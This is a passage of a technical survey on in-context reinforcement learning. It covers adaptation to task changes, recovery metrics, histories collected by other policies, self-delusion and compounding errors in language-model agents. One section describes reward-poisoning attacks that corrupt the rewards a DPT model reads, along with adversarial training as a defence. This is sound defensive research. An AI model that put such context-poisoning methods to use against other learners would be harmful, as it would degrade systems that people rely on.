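Better inference alone doesn't remove the delay. Suppose a Bayesian learner knows the two payoff probabilities but not which arm has which, and believes that the arms never swap. Each reward from A or zero from B multiplies the odds that A is better by 4, and each opposite result divides them by 4. After 100 pulls, the odds are about $4^{60}$ to 1 in favour of A. After the swap, the exponent falls by 0.6 per pull on average, so this learner also needs about 100 pulls to return to even odds.

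A DPT model trained perfectly on fixed bandits of this kind would have the same beliefs, though a real network might extrapolate differently.

Now suppose the only change to the Bayesian learner is that it assigns a 1% probability to a swap on every pull. After a run of rewards from A, three zeros in a row are enough to raise its estimated probability that the arms have swapped above 50%. It detects the real swap in under five pulls on average.

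### Remembering too much and forgetting too much

Run and Ding call the averaging learner's problem "context inertia", in which a long record of old evidence outweighs new evidence. They list seven such failures and a test for each. The table applies them to Darkroom.

| Failure | What the agent does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Stale imitation | Repeats a once-successful route to the old goal | Add old successes to a context that already has new evidence |
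| Context inertia | Meets new rewards but changes its route late | Lengthen the old history and keep the new evidence the same |
| Mode collapse | Treats several different goals as one familiar goal | Compare returns goal by goal |
| Retrieval contamination | Looks up episodes from before the change | Restrict the search to valid episodes |
| Compression loss | Keeps a summary that omits the first sign of change | Keep that episode in full |
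| Action mismatch | Picks the right goal but moves the wrong way | Supply the new meanings of the actions |
| Over-forgetting | Searches from scratch when an old goal returns | Run the old goal, a new one, then the old one again |

A search that favours high returns, as in the retrieval model of Schmied and colleagues, is particularly prone to retrieval contamination, because just after the goal moves, the highest-scoring stored episodes all lead to the goal's old cell.

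The remedies for inertia can cause over-forgetting. In the earlier example with 81 possible goals and one guess per episode, finding a goal from scratch took 41 episodes on average. If the goal alternates between two cells, an agent that remembers both needs at most two episodes to find the goal after each change, while an agent that drops its old history has to search from scratch every time.

Run and Ding therefore recommend testing any memory method on one case where the agent should discard old evidence and another where it should recover that evidence. A learner that reads only recent steps would pass the first test, and one that keeps everything might pass the second.

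A short context window can also hide inertia. If an AD model reads only four episodes, then after four episodes on the new task its context no longer contains any from the old one, whether or not it learned to detect changes. Extending its window could make recovery slower. Experimenters can test whether a model distinguishes old evidence from new only if its context contains both.

### Measuring the recovery

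Ordinary regret compares a learner with the best single policy for the whole run, which can make a learner that adapts slowly look good. In the 200 pulls of the bandit example, always choosing A earns 80 before the swap and 20 after it, for a total of 100, and always choosing B earns the same total. The averaging learner earns 74 and then 26, so its regret is zero even though it preferred the wrong arm for the entire second half.

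Dynamic regret compares the learner with a policy that is optimal at each moment:

$$\text{Reg}^{\text{dyn}}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( V_t^{\star}(s_t) - V_t^{\pi}(s_t) \big)$$

$V_t^{\star}$ is the value of the best policy for the current task, and $V_t^{\pi}$ is the value of the learner's policy. In the bandit, the best policy earns 160, so the averaging learner's dynamic regret is 60. The learner with the 20-pull window has a dynamic regret of about 17, of which 12 comes from its routine trial pulls.

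Recovery time measures the delay directly. If the task changes at time $\tau$, it is the smallest $k$ for which

$$\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1} J^{\pi}_{\tau+k+i} \;\ge\; \alpha\, \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1} J^{\star}_{\tau+k+i}$$

Here $J^{\pi}$ is the learner's performance, $J^{\star}$ is the best possible performance, and $w$ is the number of steps or episodes in the average. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and $w = 1$, the averaging learner recovers after 100 pulls and the windowed learner after 10. With $\alpha = 0.95$, neither recovers, because the trial pulls limit both to 92.5% of the best possible reward even when nothing changes. The target should therefore be a level the learner reached before the change.

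Run and Ding propose stale-context sensitivity to identify the cause of a slow recovery, which neither of the previous measures does. It is the drop in performance when experimenters add outdated evidence to a valid context. Suppose the averaging learner has made 50 pulls since the swap. With only those pulls in context, it chooses B and earns 0.74 per pull. With the 100 pulls from before the swap included as well, it chooses A and earns 0.26. Its sensitivity is 0.48 per pull, so the old pulls account for the whole failure.

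### What experiments have found

Most tests of in-context learners on held-out tasks reveal little about how they handle a change partway through, because each task stays the same throughout the run. A model can learn an unfamiliar room quickly and still keep returning to the goal's old location after the goal moves. Clearing the history when the task changes doesn't test this either, since it leaves no outdated evidence to mislead the model.

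Rentschler and Roberts (2025) ran a more direct test in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*. They used reinforcement learning to fine-tune the language model Llama 3.1 on Frozen Lake, an icy gridworld. During testing, they changed the map without notice after 30 episodes. Averaged over 50 repeats, the model's return dropped at the change, then climbed almost to its earlier level.

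This shows that a model with fixed weights can recover from an unannounced change. The evidence comes from one small game, though, and Rentschler and Roberts describe their findings as a proof of concept. A new map is also usually quick to notice, because the old route soon leads into a hole or misses the goal. A change that opened a better route while the old one still worked would be harder to notice.

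Run and Ding cite *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift Via Performing Lifelong In-Context Learning* (Xu, Li and Ren, 2024) as direct work on this kind of lifelong learning. That paper's method, PSBL, trains a transformer variant to infer a probability distribution over the optimal policy's actions from the history. Like DPT, it explores by sampling from that distribution.

Xu, Li and Ren report that PSBL significantly outperformed standard meta-RL methods on test tasks from outside the training distribution, with both sparse and dense rewards. This is good evidence that PSBL can learn unfamiliar tasks, but the shift they describe is between training and testing, whereas the swapping bandit changes during the run. If PSBL's inference assumes one task per run, it would be as slow to adapt to such a change as the Bayesian learner that assumed the arms were fixed.

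Language models offer some evidence about histories that mix tasks. *Stress-Testing Long-Context Language Models* (2024) put examples from many different tasks into one prompt and tested models on one of those tasks. A model passed if the other tasks' examples did not significantly lower its accuracy. The two best of the 14 models, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash, passed 85% of the time on average. Yet all 14 scored almost perfectly on a simpler test of finding a fact in a long text.

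In controlled experiments, the failures had two causes. The models favoured whatever came last, which resembles over-forgetting, and irrelevant material distracted them, which resembles inertia. The same model can therefore be prone to both over-forgetting and inertia. These models are now several generations old, and the tasks involved no actions or rewards.

### Does training on changing tasks solve it?

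The transformer architecture seems capable of handling a change partway through a task. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) studied sequences in which the rule linking inputs to outputs switches at an unknown point. Transformers trained on these sequences predicted as well as theoretically optimal methods, which suggests that they learned to detect the switch and adapt to it. However, they only had to make predictions, so they never had to use an action to check whether the rule had changed.

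In *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025) extend the theory to choosing actions in bandits. They prove that a transformer can implement strategies that forget old data and restart, and that it can learn to approximate these strategies from training data. In their experiments, transformers matched or outperformed expert algorithms in changing environments.

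When the total amount of change is bounded, dynamic regret over $T$ pulls grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, which is close to the best possible rate. A run 1,000 times as long has about 100 times the regret, so the average regret per pull is about a tenth as large. If the arms kept swapping every 100 pulls, the total change would grow with $T$ and the bound would no longer guarantee this improvement.

Chen and colleagues note that LinUCB, a standard bandit algorithm designed for fixed tasks, can have dynamic regret proportional to the number of steps $T$ when the task changes. An algorithm distillation (AD) model that copied LinUCB would have the same weakness, so the source algorithm has to handle task changes.

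The training data must also contain changes within a single history. OmniRL trained on a huge number of tasks, but each history came from one fixed task. Run and Ding recommend mixing evidence from before and after a change in the same context, including cases where the behaviour that used to earn the most reward is now a mistake. They also recommend including histories in which an old task returns, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore all older evidence.

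Labeling every task change would make training easier, but the model could learn to rely on the labels. It would have no practice at inferring a change from its rewards.

Even a model trained on unannounced changes learns particular assumptions about them. Suppose the earlier Bayesian learner, which assumes the arms will swap, faces a different change: A keeps paying 80% of the time, while B improves from 20% to 95%. In the learner's model, one arm is always good and the other bad, so every reward from A counts as evidence that B is still bad. If the learner always picks the arm that its model rates as more likely to be better, it stays with A until an unlucky run of zeros makes it switch to B. This takes well over 100 pulls on average, compared with under five for the swap it was designed for.

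Training on changing tasks therefore solves the problem for changes like those in training, but unfamiliar changes remain difficult. A model trained with moving goals may not be prepared for a change in what its actions do. Run and Ding warn that even a very large set of random tasks can include too few changes of this kind, too few hidden changes of preference, and too few cases where an earlier task returns.

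When a model fails on an unfamiliar change, experimenters can find out why by deleting from its context everything that came before the change. If performance recovers, the model was able to learn the new task but gave too much weight to the old evidence. If it doesn't, the new task is itself too unfamiliar, and making the model better at forgetting old evidence won't help.

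## What if the history comes from another policy or contains false rewards?

A history can mislead a model even when the task never changes. The policy that collected it may behave unlike any in the training data, or somebody may have altered the rewards it contains. Discarding old entries solves neither problem, because the newest entries can be just as misleading.

### Inferring the task from the collector's habits

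Researchers call the policy that collected a history the behaviour policy. The task determines the rewards and transitions in the history, but the behaviour policy chooses the actions. If policy $\pi_\tau$ collected the training histories for task $\tau$, a perfectly trained model gives each task the probability

$$P(\tau \mid D) \;\propto\; p(\tau) \prod_t \pi_\tau(a_t \mid h_t)\, P_\tau(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

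where $h_t$ is the history before action $a_t$. If one policy collected the data for every task, the $\pi_\tau$ factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. Lee and colleagues' theorem about DPT requires uninformed data collection for this reason. If each task had its own policy, the factor stays, and the actions become evidence about the task.

A two-armed bandit, for example, might have two equally common tasks. In task A, arm 1 gives a reward 80% of the time and arm 2 gives one 20% of the time. In task B, arm 2 is better by the same margin. One policy generated every training history for task A and chose arm 1 on 90% of pulls. Another generated every history for task B and chose arm 2 on 90% of pulls.

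Now suppose the test task is A, but B's policy collects the history. It pulls arm 2 nine times and gets two rewards, then pulls arm 1 once and gets a reward.

| Evidence | Odds |
|---|---|
| Rewards alone | 4,096 to 1 for A |
| Choice of arms alone | 43,046,721 to 1 for B |
| Both together | about 10,500 to 1 for B |

The model therefore chooses arm 2, the worse arm. More data from the same policy increases the error, because each extra pull typically multiplies the odds for B by about 2.5. If both policies had recorded both tasks equally often, the choice of arms would have carried no information and the model would have correctly inferred A.

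Better training on the same data can't fix the error, because the model's inference is already correct for that data. Ma, Zhong and Wang (2025), in *Behavior-agnostic Task Inference for Robust Offline In-context Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most methods that learn from recorded data have this weakness because they approximate Bayesian inference for the training distribution. The constant $C$ in the regret bound for posterior sampling doesn't capture the problem, since it compares only how common each task is.

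The behaviour policy routinely changes between training and testing. As Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, training histories come from whatever policies recorded the data, while test histories come from the agent's own exploration. They add that sparse rewards make the problem worse. If almost every pull in the bandit gave no reward in either task, the choice of arms would be nearly the only evidence of which task it was.

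### Unfamiliar collectors on simulated robots

*Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2022) reports a direct test of histories collected by other policies. In the methods it compares, an encoder network turns the history into a vector, the task representation, which the policy takes as input. For each test task, the researchers collected the history with policies trained on other tasks.

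The paper's own method, CORRO, and two earlier methods, Offline PEARL and FOCAL, all did worse with unfamiliar histories than with familiar ones. On Half-Cheetah-Vel, where a cheetah-like robot must run at a target speed, the earlier two almost failed to infer the task, and CORRO outperformed them by a large margin. A likely reason is that a policy trained for a given speed runs at about that speed, so an encoder can infer the target from the robot's motion without using the rewards. A comparison method trained with the true task labels did not get worse on this task, but these labels are usually unavailable.

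Behavior-Agnostic Task Inference (BATI), the method from Ma, Zhong and Wang, replaces the learned encoder with a model of the environment. It looks for the task that best explains the recorded outcomes, taking the actions as given. In general form, such an estimate is

$$\hat\tau = \arg\max_\tau \sum_t \log \hat P(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \tau)$$

The behaviour policy doesn't appear in this formula. In the bandit, only the rewards would count, and the answer would be A. In experiments on MuJoCo robots, BATI interpreted histories from outside the training distribution well and outperformed other methods, even with significant noise in the environment.

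But the estimate depends on the quality of the dynamics model $\hat P$. An unfamiliar policy may visit states that the recorded data doesn't cover, where the model's predictions are unreliable. The method also can't compensate for a history with no informative rewards or transitions.

*Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps the encoder but trains it to make the behaviour policy's actions hard to predict from the task representation. This improved results on familiar and out-of-distribution MuJoCo tasks. It can't fully solve the bandit example, though, because each task there had its own policy. Any representation that identifies the task also helps predict the actions, so removing all information about the policy would also remove the information that identifies the task.

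Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, instead train the encoder together with a world model that predicts several steps ahead. They bound the error in the estimated value of a policy by

$$\frac{\epsilon^R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon^P$$

Here $\epsilon^R$ and $\epsilon^P$ are the errors in predicted rewards and transitions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Each error is the sum of the errors from compressing the observations, from the world model and from misidentifying the task. Predictions can therefore still be wrong with an accurate world model if the history leads to the wrong task representation. The bound is too loose to predict the actual value error. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a transition error of 0.01 allows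 a value error of 99 times $R_{\max}$, although no policy can earn more than 100 times $R_{\max}$.

### Learning from poor or random play

Collecting every training history with random actions would also keep the actions from revealing the task. But random play includes few good actions to imitate, so the labels have to come from another source.

The method in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026), the Decision Importance Transformer (DIT), learns from histories recorded by mediocre policies. Instead of imitating all the recorded actions equally, DIT gives more weight in its loss to those that preceded high rewards:

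$$w(s_t,a_t) \;\propto\; \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

DIT needs no optimal labels, but it can only promote actions that appear in its data. *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (Chen and Paternain, 2024) says that more than 30% of DIT's data must come from well-trained policies.

State-Action Distillation (SAD) uses only random play. To label a state, SAD tries each action once, continues at random for $N$ steps after each, and picks the action with the highest return. In a gridworld, this is the action that led to the goal soonest. If no action led to the goal within $N$ steps, SAD discards the state and tries another.

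The trust horizon is the amount of random play needed to make such a label reliable. In a bandit, it is the number of times random play must pull each arm before the arm with the highest average is probably the best one. For rewards between $-B$ and $B$, a gap of $\Delta$ between the two best arms and an error probability of $\delta$, Chen and Paternain's sufficient number is

$$N \ge \frac{8B^2}{\Delta^2} \log\frac{1+\sqrt{1-\delta}}{\delta}$$

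With two arms, $B = 1$, $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 2,940 pulls of each arm.

In a task with several steps, the trust horizon is the smallest number of steps $N$ at which the best first action also has the highest expected return when followed by random play. Chen and Paternain assume that the best action when followed by endless random play is also the best when followed by optimal play. This holds in a gridworld with one goal, where moving closer to the goal helps in both cases, but it can fail in a gridworld with two goals.

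Their counterexample has five cells in a row. The left end gives a reward of 1 per step, the right end gives 0.9, and $\gamma$ is 0.97. An agent at the right end earns a discounted total of 30.0 by staying and 30.4 by crossing to the left, so it should cross. A random walker rarely completes the crossing, so staying looks better under random play. Staying loses only about 1% of the achievable return here, but it would lose nearly 10% with $\gamma$ close to 1.

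In a 7-by-7 Darkroom, a horizon of $N = 7$ worked best. Longer horizons made the labels less accurate, probably because a random walk can reach the goal by luck after a bad first move. Shorter horizons left only states near the goal to train on.

With random training data, SAD's Darkroom returns were 149% higher than DIT's when a random policy supplied the test history, and 42% higher when the model collected its own. These margins overstate SAD's advantage because DIT was designed for data that includes some good play. DPT with optimal labels is a fairer comparison. Averaged over five problems, SAD came within 19% of DPT on supplied histories and within 12% on histories it collected itself, but in Miniworld, a 3D room that the agent sees as images, it reached only about half of DPT's performance.

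SAD works only with discrete actions, and it must be able to restart the environment from any chosen state, which is possible in a simulator but not with a fixed set of recordings. The histories supplied at test time came from the same kind of random policy as the training histories, so the results don't show that SAD can handle histories from a different kind of policy.

### False rewards

Run and Ding list context poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model's history, as an open problem. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) studied it for DPT in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*. Their attacker changes some of the rewards the model reads, but not the real rewards. It tries to minimise the real reward the model earns and is penalised if its changes exceed a budget. The model gets no sign of which rewards are false.

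Suppose arm 1 gives an average reward of 0.8 and arm 2 gives 0.6, and an attacker subtracts 1 from arm 1's reward on 40% of its pulls. The average observed reward from arm 1 falls to 0.4, so a learner that relies on averages will prefer arm 2 however long it plays. Recovery is still possible because the other 60% of arm 1's rewards cluster around 0.8, so a learner could notice the two clusters and trust the larger one.

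Sasnauskas and colleagues trained DPT to recover from corrupted histories by training attackers alongside it, and called the result AT-DPT. In each of 20 rounds, the model played 200 bandits, each with its own attacker. The attackers then learned to do more damage, while the model learned to predict the optimal action from the corrupted history.

The table gives the average regret, measured in real rewards, over 500 pulls of a five-armed bandit in which 40% of steps could be corrupted. Choosing arms at random would give a regret of about 167. The robust version of UCB discards each arm's highest and lowest rewards before averaging.

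| Learner | No attack | Attack designed against DPT | Attack designed against AT-DPT | Random corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 11.5 | 59.4 | 63.6 | 37.2 |
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 24.8 | 24.2 | 38.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 97.7 | 106.3 | 34.2 |
| Robust UCB | 15.8 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 31.8 |

The attack multiplies ordinary DPT's regret by five, although DPT withstands it better than Thompson sampling does. Adversarial training removes about three-quarters of the increase and raises regret on clean rewards by only 1.5.

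However, AT-DPT does no better than DPT against random corruption, possibly because it learned to rely on a pattern in the attacks. An effective attacker usually makes good arms look bad, so the model could learn to treat suspiciously low rewards as a sign of a good arm. Random corruption lacks this pattern. In linear bandits, AT-DPT's regret was 2.5 under attack and 3.9 without one, which fits this explanation, although the margins of error overlap.

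The training also does little against an adaptive attacker, which reads the history and adjusts how it changes the rewards. AT-DPT's regret was 88.1 against an attacker designed to beat it, not much better than DPT's 97.9. When Sasnauskas and colleagues trained the model against adaptive attackers, its regret under that attack fell to 37.1. But its regret on clean rewards was 21.3, compared with 12.1 for DPT, a much larger gap than the original training produced.

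The attackers used in training don't have to match the real attacker's exact strength. After training against attackers with a third of the budget, the model's regret under the full-strength attack on DPT was 29.3, still about half of DPT's. The training labels do need to be good, since replacing 30% of the optimal-action labels with the second-best arm raised the model's regret to 41.9 under attack and 25.9 without one.

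Adversarial training also lowered the return on clean rewards in a small gridworld with two goals, one worth twice as much as the other. Without an attack, the return fell from 306.8 to 267.4, or about 13%. Under an attack designed against DPT, adversarial training raised the return from 143.5 to 267.5.

### Disturbances in the environment

An adversary can also change the actual transitions and rewards rather than the record of them. In *Efficiently Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Generalization and Adaptation* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), an adversary's action combines with the agent's to determine the next state and reward. The paper's method, ICAG, pairs each training task with several adversaries and treats every pair as a separate task. This avoids searching for the worst possible adversary, but it requires an optimal policy for every pair.

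A variant called ICAA avoids that requirement by letting a pretrained model play the disturbed tasks. The model's earlier episodes become training contexts, and its later, better episodes supply the action labels. ICAA then retrains the model and repeats the process.

Both methods outperformed the alternatives on held-out Dark Room goals when the history came from random or expert policies. When the models collected their own histories, ICAG had the highest returns, both without disturbances and with stronger or unfamiliar ones. Robustness therefore did not visibly reduce returns in this small gridworld.

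### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Requires | Cost when the history is clean |
|---|---|---|
| BATI | A dynamics model | Ignores the collector's habits even when they are a reliable guide |
| DIT | Recorded rewards and some good play | Labels worse than optimal ones |
| SAD | Restarts from any state | About 12% below DPT with optimal labels when it collects its own history |
| ICAG | Optimal actions and examples of the disturbances | None visible in Dark Room |
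| ICAA | A pretrained model and examples of the disturbances | Labels only as good as the model's own play |
| AT-DPT | Optimal actions and simulated attackers | 13% more regret in bandits, or 76% more with adaptive attackers |

Protecting a model against unfamiliar collectors can leave it more exposed to false rewards. BATI estimates the task from the recorded outcomes and ignores the collector's habits, so false rewards would distort its estimate. If an attacker had corrupted the rewards in the two-armed bandit, but the usual policy for each task had collected the history, the choice of arms would have been more reliable evidence than the rewards.

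## Why do errors compound when a model conditions on its own actions?

When a run starts with an empty context, every action added to it is the model's own, so a bad action becomes part of the input for all later ones. The model can then drift into situations its training data never covered, mistake its own choice for evidence about the task, or imitate its own mistakes.

### Drifting away from the expert's path

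The oldest results concern imitation learning on control tasks, where a model learns to copy an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the damage from small errors can grow with the square of the episode's length. Suppose the model disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states that the expert visits, and each of the $T$ steps costs between 0 and 1. Then the model's total cost $J(\pi)$ satisfies

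$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^\star) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J(\pi^\star)$ is the expert's cost. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the extra cost is at most 4 over 20 steps. Over 100 steps the limit is 100, which is no limit at all.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do behave this badly. In a simple case that follows the formula they cite, a model has to keep writing the same digit, 0 or 1. It copies its previous output but flips it 1% of the time. If somebody corrected every mistake, it would make one in 100 steps on average. Without corrections, it makes about 29 in 100 steps, because after a flip it goes on copying the wrong digit. It makes about 0.52 in ten steps, so a run ten times as long has about 55 times as many mistakes.

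The two factors of $T$ have separate origins, and either can disappear. One comes from the reward that the model can lose after it leaves the expert's path. If the total reward in an episode is at most $R$, as in a maze with a single reward, $R$ replaces that factor.

The other factor counts the chances to leave the path. Longer demonstrations give the model more chances to go wrong, but they also contain more actions to learn from. Suppose the expert is deterministic, the model uses the same weights at every step, and some setting of those weights reproduces the expert. If the model minimises log loss on $N$ complete demonstrations, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the extra cost is at most about

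$$R\,\frac{\log(V/\delta)}{N}$$

where $V$ is again the number of noticeably different policies the network could represent. The length of the episode has dropped out, except through $R$. With a cost on every step, $R$ equals $T$ and the growth is linear. Quadratic growth is therefore a worst case for imitation in general, and good coverage by the training data can prevent it.

The effect of a mistake also depends on how easily the agent can undo it. In Darkroom, a wrong move loses the agent at most two rewards, one for the step away and one for the step back, while a wrong move beside a cliff can end the episode.

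A mistake can affect an in-context learner for longer than it affects a policy that reads only its current position. That policy's input is familiar again as soon as it returns to the right cell. An in-context learner also reads its history, which still contains the detour, so its input as a whole may remain unlike anything in training. AD is less affected than a model trained on expert play because the source algorithm's learning histories contain many detours and recoveries.

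### The left-or-right example

More training data of the same kind cannot fix every error. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a fault called self-delusion that persists even in a perfectly trained model. The paper illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, though a corridor can illustrate the same fault.

The agent stands in the middle, and the goal is equally likely to be at the left end or the right. The training data comes from an expert who knows where the goal is and steps left if and only if the goal is on the left. The model isn't given the goal's location, so its best prediction for the first action is 50% left and 50% right. Suppose it samples left.

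The model now has a step left in its context. In the training data, that step occurred only when the goal was on the left, so

$$P(\text{goal left} \mid \text{left}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0} = 1$$

The model now predicts the goal's location with certainty, based on its own effectively random action. It walks to the left end, and half the time the goal isn't there, which never happens in a training history.

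The correct probability is still 0.5. Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which reveal nothing about the task until their effects appear. For a task $\tau$, an action $a$ and an outcome $o$, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\tau \mid a, o) \propto p(\tau)\,P(a \mid \tau)\,P(o \mid \tau, a)$$

$$P(\tau \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto p(\tau)\,P(o \mid \tau, a)$$

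The first includes the probability that the expert would have chosen $a$ on task $\tau$. This is correct when the history comes from an expert, but not when it comes from the model itself. Another policy's history can cause the same mistake, but here the misleading policy is the model's own.

Outcomes don't always correct the error. In a five-armed bandit, Ortega and colleagues used an expert who picks the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. When the model pulls arm 3, the action alone multiplies the odds that arm 3 is better than any given other arm by 6. A zero reward divides those odds by 3, so they double even though the pull earned nothing. After five such pulls, the model assigns an 89% probability to arm 3 being best, whereas correct inference gives 0.1%.

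Each method had three runs of 20 pulls. When the model treated its actions as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two runs, and in one of those it pulled that arm 19 times. When it treated them as interventions, it ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs. Three runs is a small sample, but they used exact probabilities instead of a trained network, so poor training can't explain the errors.

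### Who knew the task, and what the window shows

The delusion arises only when the expert knew something that the model doesn't. An ordinary source algorithm has no access to such information, so $P(a \mid \tau)$ cancels, as in the earlier derivation of AD's posterior, and the two updates above become identical. An AD model that reads its full history can therefore safely condition on its own actions, and so can DPT when an uninformed policy collected its contexts.

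DPT benefits from the same inference when it also conditions on its own moves in the current episode. In training, those moves come from the optimal policy, so a model that has stepped left keeps heading left until the episode ends. The dataset of earlier episodes is a separate input, and the model treats the actions in it as uninformed.

Noise distillation lacks this protection because its demonstrator can already do the task. In the corridor, a step left still multiplies the odds for the left end by 1.2 if 90% of the actions are random, and by 3 if 50% are. Self-delusion might have contributed to the poor cold starts of Vintix and Vintix II, which were trained on such data, but their scores don't distinguish its effect from that of unfamiliarity.

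The fault can also occur in AD when the context window is short. The source algorithm doesn't know the task in advance, but suppose that in 90% of its training episodes it has already learned from earlier rewards which end of the corridor is right, and that it guesses in the other 10%. The model's window contains only the current episode, so it lacks those rewards. Because most steps in the training data are based on knowledge, the goal is on the left 95% of the time after a step left. At test time, the model takes its first step at random, then acts as if the goal were 95% likely to be in that direction.

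Robot experiments suggest that hidden information of this sort can matter more than drift. Many robots that learn by imitation carry out several actions in a row without using new observations, and researchers often say this helps because it gives errors fewer chances to compound. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues tested that explanation in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), using models that read only the last two observations. When the expert's actions depended only on the current observation, the benefit mostly disappeared and replanning at every step tended to work best. On a furniture-assembly task, interventions meant to reduce compounding errors had a much smaller effect than changing the expert in this way.

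With a long enough context, the models no longer benefited from acting blind. Zeng and colleagues trained on at least 200 demonstrations per task, and they suspect that compounding errors matter more when data is scarce.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Self-conditioning is a rise in a model's error rate caused by its own earlier errors in the context. The direct measurements come from language models, and the natural comparison is a model whose error rate never changes. If every step succeeds independently with probability $p$ and the model never corrects a mistake, the chance of $t$ correct steps is $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this for the horizon $H_s$, the length at which the chance of a faultless run falls to $s$:

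$$H_s(p) = \left\lceil \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} \right\rceil$$

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, so removing nine-tenths of the errors makes this horizon ten times as long.

Real agents correct some of their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that language-model agents recovered on their own from 56.8% of the errors that followed an earlier recovery, and from 76.0% when the two errors were of the same type. If a model with 99% accuracy could repair 56.8% of its errors before they did harm, its horizon would rise from 69 steps to about 160.

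Sinha and colleagues then tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running sum and reported the result. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous sum correctly, even if that sum was wrong, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically count again.

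All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on.

A longer input might explain this fall by itself. To separate the causes, the researchers replaced each model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong, while keeping the length of the history the same. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was below its starting level, so length caused some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, which is the self-conditioning effect.

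Larger models were more accurate over many turns. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct. But increasing model size did not reduce self-conditioning, and the accuracy of these models also fell as the injected error rate rose.

Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering stayed just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because the training rewards success rather than plausible continuation of the text, and because the models' reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step was not enough.

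Self-conditioning matters when a model has to carry on after a mistake, as an in-context reinforcement learner always does. It can't explain the short horizons, because a horizon ends at the first mistake and the context contains no errors before then. Suppose the error rate starts at 1% and each error in the context adds one percentage point. The model then makes an average of 1.7 errors over 100 steps and about 19 over 300, compared with 1 and 3 if the rate stayed at 1%.

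In *Pigeonholing* (2026), wrong answers from earlier turns led models to make mistakes on problems they had first answered confidently. For GPT-4.1, accuracy without the wrong answers barely predicted accuracy with them (a correlation of 0.13). For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation was 0.52, so initial confidence gave some protection. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small language-model agents that repeat a command immediately after receiving feedback that it failed. It also cites an analysis of software-repair data in which treating repeated attempts as independent overestimates the rate of success within three attempts by 17.4 percentage points.

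The evidence from realistic agents is less controlled. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that self-conditioning resembled about 20% of the failures in GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in text). Whether a step in such a task was wrong is partly a matter of opinion, and an agent can also repeat the same actions because it does not know what else to do.

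The closest result from models trained on control tasks is Laskin and colleagues' earlier finding that a model trained on expert play only matched the level of play in its prompt, while AD improved on it. In AD's training data, poor play is usually followed by better play, so a record of failures predicts improvement. Language models learn from text in which mistakes often continue in the same style. This may be why their errors tend to compound, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

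### Why a clean history can make things worse

Removing errors from the context can help a model avoid making more. When Sinha and colleagues limited a 12-billion-parameter model to its most recent turns in the running-sum task, it stayed accurate for longer. The model needs only the last reported sum for that task. A reinforcement learner that cut its history in the same way would also lose its record of which cells are empty.

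A more serious objection is that correcting the history doesn't undo actions with lasting effects. It works for the running sum because the sum exists only in the conversation, so correcting the history also corrects the state of the task. But if an agent has written a wrong value to a database, that value remains there after its history is edited.

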